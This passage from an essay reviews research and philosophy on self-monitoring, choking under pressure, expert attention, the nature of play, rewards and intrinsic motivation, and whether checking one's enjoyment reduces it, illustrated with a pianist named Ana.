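To test this, they had students sort coloured squares with symbols into two categories, learning from feedback. Some categories followed a simple rule, such as red symbols in A and green ones in B. People find such rules by trying one hypothesis after another, which takes working memory. In the other categories, three features each counted towards A or B, and the majority determined where the square belonged. Few people could put this rule into words, and people seem to learn it by feel.

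After a first round without pressure, 43 students were told that they and a partner could each earn $10 if their scores improved by 20%. The experimenter then left the room. Another 40 worked while the experimenter watched from behind a camera, supposedly filming for students and professors. A control group of 47 continued as before. The promise of money slowed learning of the simple rules but not the majority categories, while being watched slowed learning of the majority categories but not the simple rules. Students found the two kinds of pressure about equally strong, so the difference was not just that one was more stressful.

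DeCaro and colleagues also inferred from the students' answers how they had sorted the squares. Students who were being watched relied more on explicit rules in the majority categories, and the more they did so, the longer they took to learn. This is more direct evidence of the mechanism than a drop in scores alone. In a later experiment, being watched also harmed performance on a task in which people learn a sequence of key presses without trying to.

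At the party, then, Ana's waltz should be at more risk than her improvisation, to the extent that improvising takes planning. If she were alone, composing a fugue on paper for a large prize, thoughts about the prize would be the greater risk.

Christensen and colleagues noticed a problem with this division: almost the same offer of money left performance on DeCaro's proceduralised tasks unharmed but made Beilock and Carr's golfers choke. DeCaro's experimenter left the room, while Beilock and Carr's stayed to call out the position for each putt and measure where the ball stopped. The golfers may have choked because someone was watching them try to win the money. This is only a guess, but researchers could test it by having golfers putt alone for money.

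Other evidence is mixed. Pennanen and Oksama (2026), in *Pressure in the spotlight*, describe an experiment where table-tennis players made worse decisions when something was at stake and hit worse shots when someone was watching, as DeCaro would predict. But they also cite findings that rewards can harm simple movements, and Clément Belletier and his colleagues found that an experimenter's presence can harm tasks that depend on controlled attention. According to the Psychonomic Society's *If you're smart you won't stack the dishwasher*, Belletier's team reasoned that people with more working memory have enough to spare to think about the observer as well as the task.

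Pennanen and Oksama ran their own comparison with 30 students, who played a computer game with four panels. In each panel a pointer slid to the right, and the student had to click a button when the pointer met a target. The students played ten one-minute rounds alone, ten for a reward and ten while an experimenter filmed them, in varying orders. The researchers preregistered their predictions that the reward would lower scores, because the game demands constant switching of attention, and that the observer would make no significant difference.

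Neither kind of pressure detectably changed the students' scores, which averaged 126 alone, 124 while watched and 128 with a reward at stake. Their pupils were larger under pressure, a sign of stress, but the students did not report significantly more anxiety. Pennanen and Oksama then looked only at the 15 students whose pupils had grown most. These students averaged 136 alone and 109 when watched, and they clicked too early more often when watched. Their average with the reward, 127, was not reliably different from either score.

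This is weak evidence that being watched disturbs fine movements, because the researchers chose the subgroup after seeing the data and did not adjust for the number of comparisons they made. Oddly, since the average for all 30 barely changed, the other 15 students must have scored about 22 points *higher* when watched, though one extreme score in that condition may account for part of this. No one had practised the game for more than about half an hour, so it is also unclear how much of a procedure the students had developed that being watched could disturb.

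Ana may also have missed the run for reasons largely unrelated to her attention. The Psychonomic Society's *Choking under pressure* describes a theory that the fear of losing something disrupts movement through over-arousal, whatever the performer knows about her skill. Barbara Montero writes in *Choking Under Pressure* that anxiety diverts blood to the large muscles and leaves the hands cold. A pianist with cold, trembling fingers can miss a run even when her attention is where it should be.

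### Whether it is worse to attend to the body

Many coaches now tell people to focus externally, on the effect of a movement, rather than internally, on the body. They would tell golfers to think about the club rather than their arms, and Ana to think about the sound rather than her fingers. The advice goes back to experiments that Gabriele Wulf and her colleagues published in 1998, in which people on a ski simulator learned faster if they focused on its wheels rather than on their feet. If an internal focus is generally harmful, the harm that explicit-monitoring theorists describe would be a special case.

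In 2021 Chua and colleagues pooled the published experiments and found that people performed better with an external focus. The average difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation (g = 0.26). On tests of how well people retained a skill after practice, it was 0.58. But researchers are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, so a simple average of published results will be too high.

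McKay, Corson and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting bias, not external focus*, re-analysed the same data to allow for this. They fitted 36 statistical models with different assumptions about whether there was a real effect, whether it varied between studies, and how journals and researchers had filtered the results, then averaged the models, giving more weight to those that fitted the data better. The estimate for performance fell to 0.01, with a 95% credible interval from 0 to 0.17, and the data favoured no average effect by more than five to one. For retention the estimate fell to 0.15.

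Attention can still make a difference when the average effect is near zero. The effects varied between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.40. If they follow a bell curve around zero, an external focus helps by more than 0.40 in about one situation in six, and an internal focus helps by that much in another one in six. Some of this variation may come from differences in method. McKay and colleagues also warn that they may have corrected too much, and that nobody has a validated way to check whether people follow the instructions.

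These results don't refute the explicit-monitoring theory of choking, which is about skilled people under pressure. The pooled experiments include many learners and compare two instructions, usually with little at stake. Attention to the body could be harmless on average and still ruin Ana's run at the party. But defenders of the theory can no longer support it by saying that attending to the body is generally bad for performance. They should also worry about their own experiments, which are small too (Beilock and Carr had 16 or 18 people in each group) and may have been subject to the same publication bias.

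Ana has no good reason to expect that thinking about the sound will always help her more than thinking about her hands.

### Whether experts act without thinking

The explicit-monitoring theory relies on a picture of expertise in which only beginners need to think about what they are doing. Hubert Dreyfus defended the boldest version of this view. In a 1986 book, he and his brother Stuart described how learners start by following rules and gradually come to recognise whole situations. In their account, experts see what a situation calls for and do it without applying rules or deliberating. Dreyfus called this absorbed coping.

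The brothers supported this by testing the chess master Julio Kaplan, who played at about five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. Dreyfus later added the case of Chuck Knoblauch, a New York Yankees baseball player who could no longer make the easy throw to first base. Knoblauch could still make difficult throws when the play left him no time to think. Dreyfus concluded that Knoblauch failed when he stepped back and thought about what he was doing.

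On this view, Ana was not at risk of choking while the waltz absorbed her. She missed the run because she stopped being absorbed in it, and trying harder would only take her further from the state in which she plays well.

The examples don't establish that much. Kaplan's games show that a master can play good fast chess while part of his mind is busy, but he might have played better without the numbers, and he might still need to deliberate in a slow game. Knoblauch may have begun to think about his throws because they had started to go wrong. Christensen and colleagues complain that philosophers of skill have relied too much on anecdotes like his.

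Cause and effect are also hard to separate in one of the best experiments on experts. Rob Gray had skilled baseball players bat in a simulator and asked them, at random moments, whether the bat was moving up or down. Under pressure they batted worse but answered this question more accurately, which suggests they were attending more to their swing. Christensen and colleagues note that the players might have started attending to their swing because they were missing the ball.

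Montero rejects the picture altogether. She thinks experts often perform at their best while consciously thinking about what they are doing. In many of the experiments that seem to show otherwise, the researcher tells skilled players to attend to something they would normally ignore. In one, footballers dribbled worse when they had to say which side of the foot had last touched the ball, but the instruction may have distracted them simply because it was strange. Christensen and colleagues make a similar point about driving. Drivers have to be aware of the cars around them, but a driver who had to look for red cars and name their make would probably drive worse.

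Montero also cites an experiment by Suss and Ward in which expert shooters monitored their trigger finger, which shooters presumably do care about, and shot just as well as when they attended to something unrelated. Adam Nicholls and his colleagues asked elite athletes to keep diaries of how they coped with stress. The athletes often wrote that they had increased their effort and attention, and they rated this as more effective than other methods. The study was small, and athletes may be wrong about what helps them.

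If Montero is right, Ana may have missed the run because of what she was thinking about, rather than because she was thinking at all. She may have thought about something that has no place in her playing, such as the angle of her thumb, or about what the guests would say. She might have done better to concentrate harder on what she usually listens for. But if every instruction that harms performance counts as unnatural, no experiment could count against Montero's objection. To avoid this, researchers would have to find out beforehand what experts in a particular skill normally attend to, and then ask them to attend to that.

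Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain (2016) propose a middle position in *Cognition in Skilled Action*, in which thinking and automatic processes work together at different levels. For the most part, thought guides strategy while execution is automatic. At the party, Ana might notice that her friend's piano has a heavier touch than hers and decide to play the waltz a little slower. She can then play it at the new speed without consciously directing each finger.

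Christensen and colleagues hold that an expert's attention can move quickly from strategy down to fine details of movement and back. If a key sticks, Ana can attend to one finger for a moment and then return to the phrase. Beilock and Carr's experienced golfers also seem to have attended to their movements again when they used the crooked putter. They putted less accurately than with a normal club, but still better than the beginners. A runner who "makes it happen" at the end of a marathon, checking her breathing and her shoulders, also fits this account better than Dreyfus's.

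Christensen and colleagues can also explain why experts' performance looked automatic in the laboratory. The golfers putted repeatedly from 1.5 metres on a carpet, and Gray's batters faced hundreds of virtual pitches of only two kinds. Such easy tasks leave experts little to think about. A golfer putting on a sloping green in the wind might remember the putt in detail, and might putt worse if she had to listen for a word. Researchers could check this by giving experts the same distracting task in easy and difficult conditions. If the distraction did no more harm in difficult conditions, that would count in favour of Dreyfus.

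On this account, pressure overwhelms Ana's control over her attention, which may get stuck on her fingers when it should be on the shape of the phrase, or may shift to the guests. The account sensibly allows for both explicit monitoring and distraction, since there is evidence for each, but it is imprecise because it doesn't yet specify which will happen to whom. Still, it fits the findings better than the claim that experts never think. The dribbling and batting experiments show fairly convincingly that attention to the steps can disrupt a practised movement, but experts can also attend to their movements in ways that don't disrupt them.

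### Wrong notes and a good evening

The researchers in these experiments recorded where golf balls stopped, how often batters missed and how long students took to learn a category. Pennanen and Oksama also asked about anxiety and workload. None of them set out to measure how much people enjoyed putting or batting, or how absorbed they were. The argument about Ana's evenings at the piano is about what is good for her, but these findings only cover what people can do while they monitor themselves.

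How well a performance goes is distinct from the good the player gets from it. Ana might miss the run, laugh along with the guests and enjoy the improvisation that follows as much as she does at home. Another pianist, after a month of practice in front of a camera, might play every note correctly and be miserable throughout.

Ana might still have worried about the mistake for the rest of the party, or the attention to her fingers that caused it might also have ended her absorption in the music. In the second case, she would have lost that absorption even if she had played every note correctly, and nobody listening would have known.

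## Play: whether it survives being watched, scored and justified

Play complicates the idea that self-monitoring destroys some goods. Players can become as absorbed as any climber or pianist, but they also have to know that they are only playing.

After the music at the birthday party, Ana's friend hands out paper grocery bags. The guests put them over their heads and stumble around the room, trying to pull off one another's bags. Anyone who loses their bag is out. In the end one man is still groping about while everybody else tries not to laugh, because he doesn't know he has won. By the next morning nobody will care who won. In *Games*, the philosopher Nguyen calls this his favourite "stupid game", meaning a game that is fun only if people try to win, although the best part is when they fail.

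### What counts as play

In *Homo Ludens*, the Dutch historian Johan Huizinga (1949) complained that scientists explained play by its uses, such as training the young or burning off spare energy, without explaining what makes it fun. He described play as voluntary ("Play to order is no longer play"), separate from ordinary life, and limited in time and place. Players gain nothing material from it, yet it can absorb them completely.

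The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer held that play fulfils its purpose only if "the player loses himself in play" (quoted in Coyne 2016, *Nature as the site of hermeneutical play*). First Things' *Interpretive play* cites a summary by the scholar Joel Weinsheimer, according to which taking a game seriously means belonging to it, and a player who belongs to it can't also inspect it as an object. On this view, a guest who stands wondering what sort of game this is has stopped playing.

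Bernard Suits, whose book *The Grasshopper* came out in 1978, defined game-playing rather than play in general. His short version is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The full definition, which Nguyen discusses in *The Forms and Fluidity of Game Play*, has four parts:

- The players try to bring about something that one could describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole.
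- They use only means that the rules permit.
- The rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole.
- The players accept the rules just because this makes the activity possible.

Without the last part, the definition would cover too much. An honest person also gives up some efficient means of getting what she wants, but she does it to be good.

Suits thought that make-believe fitted his definition, because children playing Cops and Robbers are trying to keep a story going for as long as possible. Nguyen replies that a child who gets shot often dies dramatically and ends the story, which would make no sense if the aim were to prolong it. The safer claim is that Suits defined one important kind of play. His definition covers the paper bags but probably not most of Ana's evenings at the piano. But on a night when she forbids herself the black keys, just to see how she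 copes, she is playing a game too.

### Whether people play for the sake of playing

Huizinga and Suits both held that play, like flow, is autotelic, meaning people do it for its own sake. Philosophers disagree about whether the idea is clear enough to define anything.

Reimer's *Play as an Autotelic Activity* (2024) defends the view that play is autotelic, or an end in itself, against an objection by Stephen Schmid. Suppose guests are playing a game with bags on their heads. If someone asks them why, they will say that it's fun, which makes the game look like a means to fun. Schmid also couldn't find any property of an action that would make it an end in itself. He proposed dropping the term "autotelic" and defining play as something people do for intrinsic reasons, such as fun or challenge.

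Reimer answers that to call an activity an end in itself is only to say that a person's reasons stop there. He also separates the activity from the moves within it. Suppose a man bakes a cake because he likes baking. He breaks the eggs to make the batter, and each step aims at a finished cake, but he isn't baking in order to have cake. In the same way, a basketball player can make every move in order to win and still play the game for its own sake. Even if she loses, the game was worth playing, which it wouldn't have been if she had only wanted the prize money.

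As for fun, Reimer asks whether people would skip the activity if they could have the feeling without it. Someone who takes a drug for the euphoria would gladly skip swallowing the pill, but someone who plays tennis for fun wouldn't skip the tennis, because her pleasure consists in being absorbed in it. Reimer borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle about a man who enjoyed digging. Ryle wrote that the digging "was his pleasure, and not a vehicle of his pleasure".

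This is a good answer to Schmid when the fun really is absorption, but many people have mixed motives. Nguyen and his spouse took up racquetball to keep fit. If a pill would keep them equally fit, they might well give up the game, in which case they aren't playing for its own sake by Reimer's standard. On the court, though, Nguyen tries "with all my might" to win. A person can therefore be absorbed in a game that she plays for some other reason, so we can't use autotelicity to identify when people are absorbed.

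### Trying to win without caring who won

Nguyen explains this by separating the goal of a game from a player's purpose in playing it. The goal is what she aims at during the game, such as pulling off the other bags. Her purpose is her reason for joining in, such as having a laugh with her friends. In achievement play, people want to win, either for its own sake or, like a professional poker player, for what winning brings. In striving play, they take on a temporary interest in winning for the sake of the struggle.

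As evidence that striving play exists, he says he would turn down free racquetball lessons. If he became much better than his spouse, their games would be less fun and they would probably stop playing. Someone who valued winning for itself would take the lessons. Stupid games are also evidence. In Telephone, players whisper a message round a circle and laugh at what comes out at the end. Nobody would laugh if they garbled it on purpose, so they have to try in earnest to get the message through, even though they would be disappointed if they succeeded.

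Ana has two layers of motive while she has the bag on her head. She wants to pull off the other bags, and she wants to do that to have a good time with her friends. Nguyen argues that she must largely forget the second motive while she plays. If she kept reasoning from it, it would make sense to put off winning to prolong the struggle. He tells of a ten-year-old who enjoyed beating his father at Monopoly so much that he kept slipping him money to keep the game going. People find the story funny because the boy hasn't quite grasped what playing a game involves.

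The Monopoly story is weaker evidence than it seems, because the boy wanted as much beating as possible, which is an odd thing to want from a game. On Reimer's account, someone who plays for the sake of playing wants to play the whole game properly and has no reason to drag out any part of it. So Ana could keep in mind that she came for a good game and still pull off the last bag as soon as she found it.

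Nguyen's other reason is more convincing. A game can't absorb people unless winning feels important to them. When a hand brushes Ana's bag, she gets a small shock that she would hardly get if she were telling herself the result didn't matter. If Nguyen is right, having fun at a party is partly a self-effacing aim, one that people achieve best when they aren't consciously pursuing it.

The outer motive can't disappear completely, though. Nguyen points out that if he plays Charades so aggressively that everyone else is miserable, he may win but has failed in his purpose. To avoid that, he has to notice their faces and ease off. Good hosts do this all evening while they play. Their purpose seems to take up hardly any attention until something goes wrong, much like a parent's listening for a baby in the next room.

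### Knowing that it is only play

Huizinga evidently thought that people could be absorbed in a game and know that it was one. In his summary definition, which Labaree (2021) quotes in *Johan Huizinga on the Centrality of Play*, play stands "quite consciously" outside ordinary life and absorbs the player utterly. A shorter definition, quoted in the article *Homo Ludens* (2022), includes the player's consciousness that play is different from ordinary life. Huizinga does sometimes come close to suggesting that self-awareness destroys play, as Gadamer's talk of players losing themselves can also suggest. He wrote that absorption can, at least for a time, abolish the feeling that one is "only" pretending.

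The anthropologist Gregory Bateson (1972), in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, gave a reason why players must know they are playing. Animals at play do many of the things they do in a fight, so they need a way to tell each other "this is play". His essay on play and fantasy gives the example of a playful nip, which stands for a bite but doesn't mean what a bite would mean. If one of two dogs loses track of this, they soon start fighting. The guests at the party are in the same position, since grabbing at someone's head would normally be an assault. Bateson also described interactions built around the question "Is this play?", such as initiation rites in which newcomers can't be sure that the threats are a joke.

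Players usually know that they are playing without thinking about it, as Sartre's man knows he is counting cigarettes. Gadamer also granted that players know play is only play, but thought they don't have this in mind as they play. A dog can take care not to bite too hard without thinking about itself.

Some players even think explicitly about the pretence while they play. Huizinga tells of a four-year-old who was sitting at the front of a row of chairs, playing trains, when his father hugged him. "Don't kiss the engine, Daddy," the boy said, "or the carriages won't think it's real." He obviously knew that the carriages were chairs, and he was thinking about how to keep up the illusion, but his remark was also part of the game.

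Adults do something similar when they play ironically. One guest at the party puts on a film villain's voice and swears to destroy the birthday girl. He knows exactly how he looks and is joking about how much he wants to win, but he still lunges for every bag within reach. Another guest doesn't try to win. He wears his bag with a weary smile and stands still until somebody takes it off. Suits called this kind of player a trifler, someone who recognises the rules of a game but not its goal. As Mitchell recounts in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, Suits distinguished the trifler from the cheat, who recognises the goal but not the rules, and from the spoilsport, who recognises neither.

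How much reflection a game can take also depends on the kind of game. Nguyen observes that if a child stops a game of House to ask what the rules are, the others may be annoyed, because she has interrupted the world they were imagining. A chess player who stops to ask about the rule for capturing a pawn in passing doesn't disrupt the game in this way. Nguyen concludes that nobody can be a spoilsport at chess, which seems too strong, since a player can spoil the game by repeatedly sighing that the pieces are only bits of wood. But she spoils it by mocking the goal, which a question about the rules doesn't do.

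Play therefore allows more self-monitoring than one might expect. Ana can attend to her movements, as people mostly do in Twister. She can be aware of her audience, as Charades requires, and Huizinga counted performances among the higher forms of play. She may play worse because people are watching, as she did in the waltz, and still be playing. She also needs some awareness of herself and the others to know that the grabbing is friendly and to notice when it stops being friendly.

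But she can't choose her moves for the sake of her enjoyment, or keep asking during the game whether it is worth her time. If she leaves the last bag alone because she is having a nice evening, or drifts about thinking that a grown woman ought to be doing something else, she is no longer trying to win. She can, however, notice that she is having fun and go on grabbing. Noticing might reduce the fun, but that is a question for experiments rather than for these philosophers' arguments.

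### Rewards for playing

Psychologists have run many experiments on whether rewards spoil play. In the middle of the twentieth century, most psychologists explained behaviour by the rewards that followed it. As *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) recounts, play and exploration didn't fit, because people and animals do both without any outside reward. This raised the question of what adding one would do.

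In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett ran an experiment with 51 nursery-school children aged three to five who had all shown they liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Each child drew for a few minutes in a separate room. Some had agreed beforehand to draw in order to win a "Good Player" certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon. Others received the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and the rest neither expected nor received one. A week or two later, the teachers put the pens out in the classroom again, and observers recorded how much of their free time the children spent drawing.

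The children who had drawn for a certificate later spent 8.6% of their time drawing, compared with 16.7% for those who had received no certificate and 18.1% for those given one as a surprise. The harm evidently came from drawing in order to get a certificate, not from receiving one. The children who expected a certificate also drew worse pictures in the first session, according to judges who didn't know who had been promised one.

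Lepper, Greene and Nisbett thought these children had come to see their drawing as something they did for the certificate. If so, the children drew a false conclusion about their own motives and lost some of their interest because of it. The results also fit another explanation, that the bargain made drawing feel like something adults wanted from them, which would be closer to Huizinga's point about playing to order.

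Some rewards can reduce people's interest in an activity, but researchers disagree about which ones do. Lepper, Corpus and Iyengar (2005) describe the rewards that did harm in the early experiments as superfluous, conspicuous and dependent on doing the activity. Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled 96 experiments in 1994 and concluded that rewards do little harm in general. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments in 1999 and found that people rewarded simply for engaging in a task later chose to do it less, by about 0.40 of a standard deviation. For rewards given for good performance, the reduction was 0.28. In 2001 Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko replied with a review of 145 studies. They agreed that rewards can reduce interest in enjoyable tasks when people expect them and don't have to do particularly well to earn them, but they found no such harm from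 rewards tied to how well people did.

Both sides accept an effect like the one in the nursery school. The average effects may be too high, for the same reason that the average benefit of an external focus was, but at least two teams that favored opposite sides found the effect.

Deci and his colleagues also found that praise *increased* interest, by 0.33 of a standard deviation in what people later chose to do, though children benefited less than students. Praise is also a judgment of the player, so the trouble with the certificate can't simply be that the children were being assessed. The harm from rewards was much smaller when researchers asked people how interested they were. For rewards given just for taking part, it was 0.15, compared with 0.40 for what people chose to do. People may lose some of their taste for an activity without realising it, or they may enjoy it as much as before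 but expect a reward next time. A survey question about interest would reveal little of the change in either case.

### Scores that outlast the game

Most games would be worse without a score. Players use points to know what to aim for, and stop caring about them when the game is over. Nguyen worries about scores that people go on caring about. In what he calls value capture, someone starts with rich and rather vague reasons for doing something, encounters a simple measure of it, usually a number, and gradually lets the number replace the reasons. In one of his examples, a person buys a fitness tracker for her health and ends up caring about her step count.

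Suppose Ana installs an app that counts her minutes at the piano and how many days in a row she has played. At first it gets her to sit down on evenings when she would have looked at her phone. After two months she has a run of 61 days. On the 62nd day she is tired, so she plays scales for ten minutes with the television on, and feels relieved that the run is safe. Nobody has paid her or ordered her to play. She has started treating the count like points in a game, except that this game has no end after which she would stop caring about the points.

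Value capture is harder to detect than the effect of the certificate. The nursery-school children drew less, so anyone who timed them could see the change. Ana plays more, so timing her would suggest that she likes the piano more than ever. Asking whether she is satisfied might not reveal the loss either, because she could be truly pleased with her 61 days. To find out what she has lost, an observer would have to know why she used to play, and she may never have put that into words.

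The evidence for value capture is also weaker. Nguyen argues mostly from examples, and no experiment comparable to the drawing study shows how often people's reasons narrow in this way. Some people use a count to get started and forget about it once they are enjoying themselves. Others may decide on reflection that the steps are what they want. A score does harm only if it replaces a better reason, so we can't say that Ana's app has made her evenings worse without a view about what was good in them.

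### What play is good for

In *The Grasshopper*, Suits argues that playing games is the ideal of existence, because nothing else would be left worth doing in a Utopia where machines met every need. As Mitchell describes it, people there would eventually tire of travelling and lying on beaches and turn to games, such as building houses by hand for the challenge and doing science for its own sake.

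Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, replies that people who have always had to work for things can't imagine a culture in which nobody does, so they don't know what its games would be like and have no good reason to accept that such games would make an ideal life. Also, having nothing left to do but play games doesn't show that playing them is the best thing one could do, since people on a desert island with one book would read it constantly, whatever it was.

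The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks games are valuable because they let people achieve something difficult, such as climbing a hard route or winning a good game of chess, even when the result is useless. But as Nguyen summarises the argument, games rank rather low, because other tasks, such as finding a cure for cancer, are useful as well as difficult. Until people have solved their practical problems, they would do better to take on tasks of that kind.

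Nguyen thinks that Hurka reaches this result by valuing games for something they share with much other work. Nguyen himself values games for the quality of the struggle. A climber, for example, feels her own movement solve the problem of getting up the rock. When a task demands all of a person's ability but no more, she can experience a harmony between her abilities and the world. This harmony is rare in ordinary life, because tasks such as grading papers weren't designed to suit the human mind. Games are designed to provide it, which is why Nguyen regards them as an art form.

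Nguyen's complaint about Hurka applies to some extent to his own account, since he says people find the same beauty in fixing an engine or working through a proof. Games differ in that designers can make such moments more frequent and more intense, but Hurka could reply that designers do the same for difficulty. They still disagree about whether the experience of struggling is valuable in itself or only when it leads to success at something hard.

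Suits, Hurka and Nguyen differ most clearly over play that achieves nothing. Suits thinks a game is no worse for producing nothing useful, since his Utopians have no use for products. Hurka would see some value in a useless game if the players did something difficult, but he would find little of what he values in the paper-bag game, which was won mostly by luck. Nguyen would ask what the game was like to play.

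Nguyen has a good example in *Sign*, a role-playing game based on deaf children in Nicaragua who invented their own language in the 1970s. Each player has a private truth to communicate, such as the fear of becoming like one's parents. The players sit in silence and make up signs, and whenever one of them feels misunderstood, she marks her hand. Nguyen added a rule that nobody may reveal afterwards what their truth was. So the players never learn whether they succeeded, and they all agree that the game is better that way, even though on Hurka's account success should matter a good deal to the value of playing.

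Suits's Utopia ends because its inhabitants start to judge their lives and decide that, if those lives are merely games, they are scarcely worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than houses built by computers, then pass laws against the computers, and finally forget that carpentry was ever a game. Suits invented the story, so it isn't evidence of how people would behave, but it illustrates the prediction from the argument about Ana that people who step back to judge a good of this kind will value it less.

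Whether they would be wrong to do so depends on what play is worth. On Hurka's view, Ana is right to think the next day that the paper bags were fun but didn't amount to much. Nguyen's view implies that she is leaving out most of what was good about them, and that she would need to remember how it felt when a hand brushed the top of her bag.

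## What happens when people check whether they are enjoying themselves

Halfway through the paper-bag game, Ana might ask herself whether she is having fun. She would keep playing, but she could enjoy it less than before. To test this, researchers have to get some people to check their enjoyment during an activity, leave others alone, and compare how much the two groups enjoy it. But researchers usually measure enjoyment by asking people about it, so the second group also ends up checking, only later.

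### Listening to Stravinsky

*The pursuit and assessment of happiness may be self-defeating*, a 2003 book chapter by Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein, describes the best-known experiment on monitoring one's own enjoyment. The researchers played people Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, which they chose because it is complex and discordant enough to leave listeners unsure how they feel about it. One group just listened. Another tried to feel as happy as possible. A third used a sliding scale to show how happy they were from moment to moment, and a fourth tried to feel happy while also using the scale.

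Before and after the music, everyone rated their happiness and their mood on nine-point scales and adjusted a drawing of a face to somewhere between a frown and a smile. The researchers mixed these questions with others about music so that people who were only listening wouldn't guess the study was about their mood. Those who had used the slider came out less happy than those who hadn't, on both the number scale and the face. Trying to be happy also lowered people's ratings, though mainly on the mood question.

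Schooler and colleagues suggest that monitoring could reduce pleasure by taking attention away from the music, making listeners miss subtle things they would have liked, or leading them to compare the experience with a better one. But participants used the slider only to rate their happiness, so we can't tell whether they lost pleasure because they were checking their happiness or because they had to operate a slider during a difficult piece of music. A group that used the slider to track how loud the orchestra was would have helped distinguish these explanations.

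The paper also notes that the slider may not have reduced anyone's pleasure. People who only listened may have reasoned afterwards that they must be happier, since they had just been listening to music, while people who had tracked their feelings throughout had a more accurate idea of how they felt. If so, monitoring made the reports more accurate, and people who don't monitor themselves overrate their enjoyment. Ana's seven for her evening at the piano would then be too high, which is the opposite of what the argument about her requires.

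A third possibility is that people who used the slider enjoyed the music as much as the others but judged it by a stricter standard. To separate the three possibilities, researchers would need to compare the two groups using a sign of pleasure that doesn't depend on asking, such as activity in the muscles people use to smile.

| What the slider did | Signs of pleasure during the music | Match between people's ratings and those signs |
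|---|---|---|
| Reduced pleasure | Weaker than in other listeners | About as close |
| Made reports more accurate | As strong | Closer |
| Made people stricter | As strong | About as close, with lower ratings throughout |

In practice, facial expressions are an unreliable measure of enjoyment. In Ruch's 1995 review of 25 humour studies, the correlations between how funny people found something and how amused they looked ranged from −0.30 to nearly 1. Researchers could instead see who chooses to hear the piece again, but a listener who has wrongly concluded that she didn't enjoy it may also choose not to.

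Schooler and colleagues discuss two older experiments with different implications. Cupchik and Leventhal found in 1974 that cartoons seemed less funny to people who were asked to scrutinise their own amusement. In 1998, Ariely gave people a series of painful stimuli and had half of them rate the pain continuously as well as at the end. Their final ratings depended less on how the pain had risen and fallen than the other group's did. Schooler and colleagues suggest that these people used the average of the ratings they had already given. If Ana had rated her evening every ten minutes, she might have based her answer the next day on those ratings and hardly on her memory of the music.

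### New Year's Eve, 1999

The same chapter contains a field study often cited as evidence that trying to have a good time spoils it. In the last week of December 1999, the researchers asked 475 people how they planned to celebrate New Year's Eve and how much they expected to enjoy it. Over the next two months, they asked how it had gone. The researchers report that 83% enjoyed the night less than they had expected. Among people who had planned a big party, enjoyment fell short of expectations by 2.4 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.6 for those who had planned a small celebration and 0.9 for those who had planned none.

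But this measure of disappointment is the difference between the enjoyment people expected and what they got, so people with high expectations could score as more disappointed even if they enjoyed the night more. Someone who expects a nine and gets a seven is more disappointed by this measure than someone who expects a four and gets a four, despite having a much better night. In the researchers' own analysis, each extra point of expected enjoyment went with a gap 0.82 points wider. Since that is less than a full point, people who expected more also enjoyed the night slightly more, by about 0.18 points for each extra point expected.

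Among people with the same expectations, those who planned to spend more time preparing for their celebrations enjoyed them less. One possible explanation, given in the paper, is that they kept checking whether the party was worth the trouble. They may also have been busy looking after guests. Nobody asked them what they were thinking about during the party, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

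### Explaining what one likes

When Ana tells her friend that the evening was a seven, the friend will probably ask why. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, studied what this question does to people's judgments. They had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already rated. As the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* describes, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university major. The ratings of students who hadn't explained their taste correlated with the experts' at 0.55. For those who had, the correlation was only 0.11. (Schooler and colleagues' chapter gives 0.56 and 0.16, which makes no difference to the argument.)

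Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people rarely know exactly why they like a jam. When asked, people mention whatever is easiest to put into words, such as how lumpy it is, and then adjust their opinion of the jam to fit.

The experiment has some weaknesses. Most students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they may have confused or forgotten the tastes. Five students in an early version wrote their reasons straight after each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, but five people are too few to show much. Also, a student who disagrees with an expert isn't necessarily wrong about what she enjoys, since she may like lumpy jam.

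To deal with that last objection, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, had people judge for themselves. Forty-three women looked at five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as one of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. All of them then rated the posters and, as a surprise, chose one to take home. The experimenter left the room while they chose, and the posters were rolled up so that she couldn't see which one they took.

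Of the women who hadn't given reasons, 95% took a painting, compared with 64% of those who had. About three and a half weeks later, another experimenter phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, had it on the wall and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. The women who had given reasons were less satisfied than those who hadn't, by about half a standard deviation.

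Wilson and colleagues think that giving reasons pushed some women towards a poster they didn't really like, and that their usual taste returned once they got it home. But the 14 women who gave reasons and still took a painting also seem to have been less satisfied than the women who took a painting without giving reasons. They should have been just as happy if this explanation were complete, since they chose what they would have chosen anyway. The group is too small to support a firm conclusion, but something besides a bad choice may have lowered their satisfaction.

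The direction of the change matters more for Ana. Giving reasons lowered the women's ratings of the paintings and raised their ratings of the humorous posters, about which they found more good things to say than bad. So people who explain their tastes may undervalue things that are hard to praise in words, compared with things that are easy to praise. The argument about Ana depends on this kind of error, because two hours of improvising are hard to explain to a friend.

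The effect seems to vary between people. Among women who had taken few art courses, those who gave reasons ended up much less satisfied than those who didn't, but the difference was small among women who had taken more. The study was too small to establish that the two groups really differed, but Wilson had found something similar with political opinions. Someone who has learned to talk about music may be able to explain why she enjoyed playing without coming to enjoy it less.

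Answering quickly may be a simple remedy. Schooler and colleagues describe an experiment by Wilson and Lindsey in which people rated their relationship with a partner. Those who first analysed their reasons gave ratings that were less accurate predictors of their later ratings. But when people analysed their reasons and then had to answer within three seconds, their ratings predicted later ones as well as those of people who hadn't analysed anything. Ana's friend might get a better answer by asking for the number quickly and leaving out the "why".

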